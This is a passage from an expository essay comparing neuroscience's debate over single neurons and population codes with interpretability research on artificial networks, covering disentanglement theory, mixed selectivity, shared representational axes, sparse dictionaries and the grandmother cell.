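to the cost. Here Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k in unit j, and the sum covers every unit and every ordered pair of different variables. In the square, a is 1 and each mixed unit has two weights of magnitude 0.71. Each unit then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, and together they account for the difference between 8/3 and 14/3.

Whittington and colleagues also apply the theory to categories. If later stages have to read out several categories, each category should have its own group of neurons, which may explain why selective cells like those in the human medial temporal lobe exist. The brain would need such cells only for concepts that it explicitly reads out. They add that a penalty for dense activity could also produce these cells, so finding them doesn't show that this theory is the right explanation.

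A corrected version of the paper narrows one of its main results, the theorem about networks that receive only mixtures of the variables. The published version did not require the code to be linear, and the theorem is false without that requirement. Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample, a mixed nonlinear code that uses half the energy of the best linear one.

The square shows why linearity matters. Suppose each axis has a pair of units, one active for positive values and the other for negative values, much like ON and OFF cells in the retina. These units need no offsets, and their squared activities always add up to x² + y². If we measure energy use by this sum, it averages 2/3 whether the axes are x and y or the 45° mixture, so neither choice saves energy. If we measure it by total activity instead, the mixture uses slightly less, at 0.94 compared with 1.

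Evidence about nonlinear networks therefore has to come from experiments. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on pictures with one lit pixel to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When the training data included every combination of region and position, each hidden unit tended to carry only one of the two answers. Units mixed the answers when extreme combinations were removed, but not when the combinations along the diagonal were removed, even though that changed the data more drastically. Without the non-negativity and energy constraints, the separation did not appear even when the two answers were independent.

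Whittington and colleagues found a similar pattern with six independent variables. Networks separated the variables only under all of the constraints, and a penalty that encouraged sparse activity did not have the same effect. When they distorted the inputs nonlinearly, the early layers of deep networks mixed the variables and only later layers separated them. The theory may therefore fit better at stages where the brain or network has already extracted the variables than at stages where it is still computing them.

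The theorems also assume at least as many units as variables. A layer that stores three features in two units, as in the earlier example of superposition, can't give each feature its own unit. If language models represent more features than they have neurons, this theory can explain why some units are meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that the meaningful units cover every feature.

### Another source of mixed selectivity

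Rigotti and colleagues explained mixed selectivity by its usefulness, since cells that combine variables nonlinearly let a receiving cell follow more rules. The mixed units in the diamond are plain weighted sums, so they don't have this advantage and just use less energy. A cell that responds to two variables is therefore weak evidence that the brain needs the combination for a computation.

Grid cells provide a possible example. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex fire at places that form a hexagonal pattern across an enclosure. In one experiment published in 2019, the pattern shifted towards rewarded locations, while in another from the same year it didn't. Whittington and colleagues note that the animals in the first experiment ran the same routes between rewards instead of exploring freely. Many combinations of position and reward never occurred, so the data were less like a full square.

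The group reproduced the difference in a model that had to predict both its location and the objects there. When the objects moved between environments, some units represented location and others represented objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the location units shifted their firing towards the objects. Dorrell and colleagues later explained the two experiments through the range of combinations. Both explanations came after the recordings, so a stronger test would be to vary the routes and predict in advance when the grid would shift.

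Some studies of the prefrontal cortex find mixed cells, while others find cells specialized for one variable or task. Whittington and colleagues suggest that an animal trained for a long time on a few trial types could treat each one as a separate memory, which favours cells for particular combinations of variables. A task that requires new combinations of familiar variables would instead favour separate cells for each variable. This could explain the different findings, but it is a conjecture.

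### The defence of the single neuron

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, use this theory to defend the study of single neurons. They accept that populations of neurons carry out the brain's algorithms. But they argue that a single neuron's responses can reveal which algorithm the population is using, if the same few biological constraints limit which algorithms a brain can use and shape what each neuron responds to.

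In their main example, a network receives three numbers. The first two are each 1 or −1, and the network should output 1 if they match and −1 if they differ. The third number is Δ when the first two match and −Δ when they differ, so it is enough on its own to determine the answer. A network with one layer of hidden ReLU units can solve the task in two ways.

It can use the third number, with one hidden unit for positive values and one for negative values. If α is the size of a hidden unit's incoming weight and β the size of its outgoing weight, the output is correct when αβΔ = 1. The sum of squared weights is 2(α² + β²), which has a minimum of 4/Δ. Alternatively, the network can have four hidden units, each responding to one of the four possible inputs. The smallest sum of squared weights is then

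8/√(2 + Δ²).

At Δ = 0.5, the shortcut has a penalty of 8 and the four-unit solution 5.3. At Δ = 1, the penalties are 4 and 4.6. They are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. An experimenter could infer which solution the network uses from whether a hidden unit responds to two of the inputs, as in the shortcut, or to only one, as in the four-unit solution.

Devon Jarvis and colleagues, who had introduced the task in 2025, derived the same switching point from how quickly networks learn each solution. The example therefore doesn't show whether low cost or fast learning determines the outcome. We can also tell the two solutions apart without looking at single units, because the shortcut gives the hidden layer two distinct states and the other solution gives it four. An analysis of the whole population would reveal that difference even after a rotation.

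Grid cells and place cells offer an example closer to real practice. Principal component analysis of activity recorded while a rodent explores an open arena produces similar pictures for the two populations. But the individual cells look very different, which led researchers to build separate models of how the two populations work. This also helped them conclude that place cells serve memory, while grid cells represent spatial structure that carries over to new environments.

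Whittington and Dorrell admit that this comparison is "slightly a straw man", because recording what happens when the animal moves to a different environment would separate the populations without reference to single cells. They claim only that neurons provide useful extra constraints, a much more modest claim than Barlow's first dogma. They describe their wider thesis as "a long way from substantiated", because testing it requires knowing both the task a brain area performs and the algorithm it uses. In vision, they say, researchers often don't know even the task. Most of their argument concerns the hippocampal region and the prefrontal cortex.

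### Do separate systems share axes?

If tasks and constraints favour particular axes, separate brains and networks that face similar tasks should develop similar units. Face cells are one place to check this. In the axis model, a cell's preferred axis could point in any direction in the space of faces, but the theory of separate variables predicts that the axes should line up with independent features of faces.

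*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compared face cells in macaques with a β-VAE, a network trained to compress pictures into a few numbers that vary independently. The network receives no labels, but its numbers can correspond to features such as age or gender. These features strongly matched what single neurons encoded, and the match was closer than for the comparison models. The result supports the prediction about the axes, but it does not show that the need to save energy or the fact that firing rates can't be negative produced them, because the β-VAE separates its features under a different pressure, the training pressure toward independence.

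*Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* (Soulos and Isik, 2024) reports that features from a similar type of model also predict activity in the human brain. The study used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow across many thousands of neurons at a time, so it provides little evidence about individual cells.

Another method, which needs no list of features, is to match each unit in one system with the most similar unit in another, then rotate one system's axes and match again. Rotation preserves the distances between activity patterns, so a worse match afterwards means the systems shared specific axes as well as geometry. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report shared axes between individuals, between networks with different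 designs, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. The networks had no information about which categories matter to people, so biological importance alone can't explain the agreement.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes such agreement to the difficulty of the task. A hard task has few solutions, so systems that solve it may have to converge, even in their individual units. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Williams and colleagues tested whether the shared axes help. They trained 180 networks to classify small photographs, rewarding some for matching the units of a reference network and others for differing from them. The networks that matched were more accurate, especially when the match was in deeper layers. But the similarity measure also depended on the population's geometry, so the advantage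 may not come from the axes alone.

The nonlinear function alone may not explain specialized units either. Robinson (2025) found that whether artificial networks develop specialized neurons like those in the brain depends on how researchers train them, and not strictly on their architecture.

Agreement between a network and a brain can also be one-sided. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* describes experiments at York University in which vision models predicted the activity of primate neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' features less well. Comparisons between two brains did not show this imbalance. A model can therefore contain some units that match neurons and many others with no counterpart in the recordings.

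De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to the residual streams of 12 language models, where the theory gives the least reason to expect special axes. They compared the models with one another and with functional MRI recordings of people reading the same sentences. They chose the best-matching axis for each unit or small block of brain tissue using some of the sentences, then measured the correlation on others.

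| Compared with | Correlation, model's own axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Another language model | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain activity, set of 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain activity, set of 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The models' own axes did better than rotated axes in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both sets of brain recordings. They also better matched linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. But most of the match between models remained after rotation, so that part came from their shared geometry and not from their particular units.

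The group then searched for the rotation that gave the best match. That rotation matched other models and linguistic features far better than the models' own axes did, and matched the brain somewhat better. De Varda and colleagues call the models' own axes "partially canonical", meaning they are neither arbitrary nor the best available. According to their account of Khosla's work, axes in vision networks and sensory cortex come much closer to the best rotation. They suggest that language may require the same units to carry more kinds of information at once, so fewer units would have a single meaning.

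The models mostly acquired their special axes during training. In pairs of models that differed only in their random start and the order of their data, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 at the end. The Adam optimizer may be one cause. Because it treats each weight separately, it could lead a coordinate of the residual stream to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons and so respond to the same things they do. Nobody has yet tested whether the special coordinates are the ones that get most of their input from a few neurons.

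## How closely the two histories match

The experiments on shared axes compare brains and networks directly. Other researchers compare the histories of neuroscience and interpretability, hoping that interpretability researchers can learn from neuroscientists' experience.

He et al. list the move from single neurons to populations among their lessons from neuroscience. They see a similar shift in the feature dictionaries that Bricken's group trained in 2023.

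This comparison is only partly right. A dictionary latent does combine many neurons, but unlike in neuroscience, better recording did not prompt the change. Bricken's group also wanted each latent to have one meaning and only a few latents to be active at a time. That goal is closer to Barlow's doctrine, applied to latents instead of neurons, than to the population doctrine.

In Hu and colleagues' account, neuroscientists gradually divided the broad question of how the brain recognizes objects into narrower ones: what a cell responds to, what information cells carry together, and how their activity changes so that other brain areas can use it. Research on vision networks then took a similar path. Researchers found units that detect objects, and later found that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. Hu and colleagues warn that finding something interpretable in a network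 is not the same as finding a mechanism.

Removing a part and observing the effect may not be enough to show what the part does either. When researchers briefly silence one song region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. The sudden silencing disrupts other regions, so it exaggerates how much the bird needs this one. In language models, removing a part can instead understate its role. If a researcher deletes an attention head, a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, later parts of the network partly compensate for the loss.

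These warnings would be useful even if the two histories had little in common, but the histories must be more alike than that to support a prediction that interpretability will keep following neuroscience.

### The stages compared

The table dates each stage by influential early work. A match is close if researchers in both fields found similar things and drew similar conclusions. It is partial if they shared a finding or method but used it differently, and absent if neuroscience has no earlier counterpart.

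| Stage | Brains | Artificial networks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective units | 1953–1972: fly detectors to Barlow's dogmas | 2012–2017: cat neuron to Network Dissection | Close |
| Units with mixed responses | 1992–2013: broadly tuned face cells to mixed selectivity | 2016–2020: polysemantic units | Partial |
| Directions | 1986: population vector | 2013–2022: random directions to superposition | Close |
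| Learned dictionaries | 1996: dictionaries for photographs | 2012–2015: word vectors; 2023: activity of language models | Partial |
| Manifolds | 2012–2014: rotations and limits on learning in motor cortex | 2024–2025: circles and curves in language models | Partial |
| Return to single units | No earlier return | 2025–2026: sparse networks and circuits of neurons | Absent |

The two histories match well in their first stage. In both fields, researchers found selective units, gave them memorable names and then learned that the names overstated what the units detected, as with Barlow's fly detectors and the butterfly unit in AlexNet.

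The use of directions also matches closely. The population vector and the linear probe both take a weighted sum of many units' activity, which can recover information that no single unit reliably carries. The two fields also share an unsolved problem. If a network represents a scene by adding up one direction for each property, a blue triangle with a red square gives the same total as a blue square with a red triangle. Klindt and colleagues list this among the open problems for their 2025 theory of sparse codes. In neuroscience it is part of the long-standing binding problem, the question of how the brain joins properties that it processes separately.

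The match is weaker for mixed responses. Recordings from a prefrontal cortex neuron and a polysemantic unit may look alike, but researchers explain them differently. Neuroscientists point to the extra rules that mixing makes possible, while interpretability researchers point to the extra features that a network can store. He and colleagues suggest that each field could learn from the other's explanation. Both explanations may apply to the same system, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

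Even the term "distributed" can obscure this difference. Elhage and colleagues give the example of four neurons for shapes and four for colours. Together they can represent 16 coloured shapes, so the code is distributed over shape and colour. But each neuron has one meaning, and there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues think that some neuroscientists who wrote about distributed codes may have mainly meant this kind of code, while others meant something closer to superposition.

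He and colleagues note that manifold and dictionary methods both look for hidden factors behind neural activity, but neuroscientists usually assume that there are fewer factors than neurons, while users of sparse autoencoders assume that there are more. Sadtler's group described about 90 units with ten dimensions, whereas Bricken's group described 512 neurons with 4,096 latents. The circles and curves found in language models make the two approaches only slightly more alike, because each describes one feature, such as the day of the week, while the manifold in the motor cortex accounts for most of what the recorded units did together.

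### A different order

The stages also came in a different order. Olshausen and Field published their sparse coding dictionary 16 years before Churchland and Cunningham described rotations in the motor cortex. Olshausen and Field's model supported explanations in terms of single cells, whereas interpretability researchers adopted dictionaries to avoid relying on single units. Hu and colleagues leave sparse coding out of their outline of neuroscience, which goes from selective cells to population codes to dynamics. This omission makes the two sequences look more alike than they were.

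The order of events in AI is also less tidy than it seems. Klindt and colleagues list more than a decade of similar work on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words according to the words that appear near them. To check whether the numbers had a meaning, researchers took words with high values on one coordinate, added an unrelated word and asked people to find the intruder, such as "elephant" among "one", "two" and "three". In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues raised the score on such a word intrusion test from 46% to 92% by making the vectors sparse and non-negative. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to raise theirs from 57% to 71%.

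Dictionaries for words therefore came before most of the work on polysemantic units. The sequence from units to directions to dictionaries fits the whole field less well than it fits the one line of research that began with vision networks and moved on to language models.

The last row of the table has no precedent because neuroscientists never gave up on single cells. Researchers reported the Jennifer Aniston unit almost twenty years after the population vector. Whittington and Dorrell published their defence of the single neuron in 2026, the same year Arora's group found sparse circuits of neurons in language models. Researchers in both fields are still trying to settle the question, so neither field can rely on an answer from the other.

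The time between similar findings in the two fields has shrunk. The cat neuron came nearly sixty years after Barlow's fly detectors, but the circles in language models came only twelve years after the rotations in the motor cortex. Other choices of dates would change these numbers. Still, if interpretability has nearly caught up, the history of neuroscience is more useful for checking what interpretability researchers have already concluded than for predicting what they will find next.

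### Are the histories independent?

Agreement between two fields is stronger evidence if each reached its conclusion independently. As an invented example, suppose a field will move from studying single units to studying populations with a probability of 0.9 if populations are the better unit of analysis, and 0.3 if they are not. If two independent fields both move, the odds that populations are the better unit rise by a factor of 9, since 0.81 is nine times 0.09. If the second field always copies the first, the factor is only 3, the same as for one field alone. If it copies half the time and otherwise decides independently, the factor is about 4.4.

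Interpretability did not develop independently of neuroscience, and the borrowing began with the design of the networks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) points out that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy inspired convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. When such a network has edge detectors in its early layers and object detectors in its late ones, it resembles the visual cortex partly by design. But the designers did not choose the individual filters, so training could have produced something else.

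AI researchers also borrowed concepts from neuroscience. Le's group was looking for grandmother neurons when it found the cat neuron, and Goh's group compared CLIP's units with the Halle Berry cell. In representation engineering, researchers look for directions in a model's activity that stand for concepts, then change the activity along them. He et al. trace the inspiration for this approach to the "Hopfieldian" view in neuroscience, which explains thought through spaces of activity rather than circuits of particular cells.

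Some researchers have also worked on both brains and artificial networks. Bowers defended grandmother cells in the brain and later helped test object detectors in AlexNet. Higgins worked with Chang and Tsao to compare an artificial network with their face cells. Klindt and colleagues thank Olshausen for comments on their theory, which covers both brains and artificial networks.

This borrowing explains why both fields asked the same questions better than it explains why they found similar answers. Reading about mixed selectivity doesn't make a unit in a network respond to both cats and cars. Bricken's group had even hoped that very sparse activity would give each neuron one meaning, and found that it did not. Because this result went against their hopes, it is less likely to have been copied from neuroscience.

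The similarity could also come from how people study complicated systems. One unit is easier to study than a weighted sum, which is easier than a curved surface, so researchers might go through these stages whatever the system is like. He et al. warn that the available tools can shape what researchers study. Early neuroscientists concentrated on single cells partly because those were what they could record. AI researchers could record whole layers from the beginning but still often started with single units, perhaps because a unit shown with a few pictures is so easy to understand.

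### What full access changes

Neuroscientists record from a tiny sample of cells, so failing to find a highly selective cell proves little. In an artificial network, researchers can examine every unit and test it with far more stimuli. Gale's group showed AlexNet more than 7,000 times as many images as a patient saw in a typical screening session of the 2005 search for invariant cells.

Interventions are also more exact in artificial networks. A researcher can copy the activity of one part of a network from a run on one input into a run on another, change nothing else, and see what happens to the output. This is often technically infeasible in brains, according to He and colleagues. Living neurons are noisy, and their roles can change with the situation. Even a small circuit may perform different functions depending on the chemicals around it. An ordinary artificial network keeps the same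 weights after training, and researchers know all of them.

Failing to find selective units is therefore stronger evidence in an artificial network than in a brain. Someone who tests every unit in a layer on a large set of images and finds none that is perfectly selective has ruled out much more than someone who finds none among fifty neurons. But the result may not carry over to brains, because neurons are under different constraints, such as the energy needed to produce spikes. He and colleagues add that if brains learn by more local rules than artificial networks do, they may also divide more readily into specialized parts, which would make it easier to assign functions to places in them.

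Complete data does not guarantee an explanation. Researchers have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. A supporter of better recording could argue that the map fell short because it leaves out information such as the cells' activity.

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in several early home computers and game consoles. They could follow all of its roughly 3,500 transistors, and they treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

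"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes disabling a chip's transistors one at a time and finding some that only one of the video games needed. A neuroscientist who got this result in a brain might conclude that it contained a Donkey Kong cell. But a transistor is a switch that takes part in general operations, and no part of the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong. Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the picture, although their function had no special connection with brightness. Studying populations instead of single units was not enough either, because methods that looked for patterns across many transistors recovered signals such as the chip's clock but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

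The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a language model, since engineers designed it and it does not learn. Destroying a transistor is also a cruder test than many that interpretability researchers now use. But engineers already know how the chip works, so researchers can tell when a plausible result is misleading. Gerasimov's group likewise tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features it had chosen.

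Careful tests of behaviour can reveal things about a network that full access to it does not. Designers know what they train a vision network to do, but not how it will do it. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed networks pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. The networks relied more on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. A researcher who assumed that the networks recognized objects as people do would have looked for the wrong features inside them.

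### Dictionaries for brain recordings

Comparing histories tests only indirectly whether the same units of analysis suit brains and networks. Researchers can also apply the same method to both, as Klindt and colleagues did in their 2023 paper. They used a program to score how interpretable a unit or direction is. The program takes the nine images that most excite the unit or direction, then predicts which of two other images will also excite it strongly by picking the one that looks more like one of the nine. The unit or direction counts as interpretable if the program is usually right. People had already done a similar task for units in a vision network. The program predicted their choices moderately well in the early layers, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, but less well in later ones.

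To find directions, the researchers sorted images into groups that evoked similar patterns of activity and used the centre of each group. They tried this on a vision network and three sets of brain data:

- 449 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, with 1,379 pictures of faces and objects
- 159 neurons in face patch AM, with 2,100 pictures of faces
- functional MRI from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs.

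In the network and in all three sets of brain data, the directions were more interpretable than the units. In the MRI data, the directions also transferred better between people and between recording sessions. But MRI combines the activity of many neurons, so only the other two sets are evidence about single cells.

The 159 neurons came from the study in which Higgins's group found that single face cells matched the features of a β-VAE. Klindt and colleagues compared the same data with 400 such networks and found that directions tended to match even better than single cells. The two results are compatible, because a neuron's own axis may match the features better than a random direction does without being the best match, as with the axes of language models.

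The method does not test superposition, though. It puts each image into a single group, while a sparse dictionary can describe an image with several latents at once. It also favours directions over single neurons, because it builds directions from groups of images and then scores them by whether their images look alike. The researchers found a similar advantage in untrained networks, so learned features can't explain all of it. Noise may also contribute in the brain data. If several neurons had the same clear meaning but responded unreliably, a direction that combined them would score higher than any one of them.

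The researchers also added together the activity of pairs of neurons. Most pairs were less interpretable than the more interpretable neuron in the pair, but some were easier to interpret. Pairing helped the most interpretable neurons least. This suggests that a recording can contain some neurons that are good units of analysis on their own and others that make sense only in combination.

A dictionary with more latents than neurons would be a better test of superposition, but the recordings may include too few neurons. By the compressed sensing condition given earlier, recovering 10,000 possible features takes some multiple of 69 neurons if ten features are active at once, and of 265 if fifty are. A recording of 159 neurons might be enough for ten active features, if the multiple is small, but probably not for fifty, and noise would raise the requirement.

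At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a different kind of dictionary for recordings, called DUNL. Its elements are short patterns in time instead of directions across neurons. DUNL treats a neuron's expected activity as a sum of such patterns, each of which begins when something happens and has its own strength on each trial:

expected activity at time t = baseline + Σ (strength of event i) × (pattern for event i at time t − tᵢ),

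where tᵢ is the time at which event i begins. The model is sparse because few events occur in any short period.

DUNL can separate two meanings in one cell's activity. Dopamine neurons respond both to how noticeable something is and to how valuable it is. In an invented example, a noticeable event adds 8, 4 and 0 spikes per second to the baseline over three successive moments, and each unit of value adds 0, 3 and 3. A noticeable event with a value of 2 then adds 8, 10 and 6 in total, while an equally noticeable event with a value of −1 adds 8, 1 and −3. Averaging the two trials gives 8, 5.5 and 1.5, which hides the difference in value. Once DUNL has learned the two patterns, it can estimate the strength of each on every trial.

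The researchers applied DUNL to dopamine neurons, to cells in the thalamus during whisker stimulation, and to responses to smells. The results support the idea that a neuron's activity can contain several separable parts. But DUNL still takes the neuron as its unit, so it does not show that directions across neurons are better units. Ba also asks whether such methods find the true components. This doubt applies equally to language-model dictionaries that change from run to run.

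*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) comes closer to the methods used for language models. It describes a sparse autoencoder applied to POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from 256 mice. The autoencoder therefore breaks down the activity of a model of the brain, not the recordings themselves. A latent might correspond to something in the mouse, or only to how the transformer solves its task. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the mouse's neurons carry the same information, and then whether the mouse uses it.

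These studies also show that neuroscience and AI interpretability now exchange ideas. According to *Beyond Black Boxes*, neuroscientists first used sparse autoencoders more than two decades ago, and Ba says that they became popular for language models after his group's work. Similar dictionaries in the two fields are therefore expected, whether or not brains and language models have similar units.

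### The grandmother cell as a useful failure

The same idea may be wrong in both fields and still help researchers in both. Barwich makes this case for the grandmother cell, which she thinks is worth studying as a failure. Neuroscientists never really disproved the idea, and most just moved on. It had attracted them because it tied together three lines of evidence: single cells respond selectively, similar cells often lie close together, and cells at later stages respond to more complex things. But it lacked a mechanism to explain how a cell comes to stand for a grandmother.

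Barwich proposes that openly treating an idea like the grandmother cell as a failure makes researchers examine the reasoning behind it and notice the alternatives it obscured. Her main alternative is that cells acquire their responses through learned associations. A cell that responded to Bill Clinton did not respond to other presidents, so it was not a detector for a category. When patients saw a picture that blended Clinton with George Bush, the cells' responses depended on which man the patients reported seeing. Some cells that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who acted with her in *Friends*. A simple chain from edges to shapes to people would not predict these results. Barwich also thinks the focus on objects drew attention away from how the brain separates an object from its background.

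Her contrast between grandmother cells and sparse coding is too sharp. A chain of increasingly selective cells can itself produce a sparse code, as she partly concedes, and associations and hierarchies can coexist. Her criticism works better against defenders who keep redefining the grandmother cell to fit new recordings, because researchers can't use a theory that fits any result to choose their next experiment.

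In interpretability, the word "feature" carries a similar risk. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for something inside a network, such as a direction, and for something in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. What a model represents is a separate question from which parts of it do the representing, though the two are easy to confuse. Neuroscientists could give up the idea of one cell per grandmother without doubting that people recognize their grandmothers. Interpretability researchers could likewise decide that dictionary latents are not a network's own units without concluding that the network doesn't represent the bridge.
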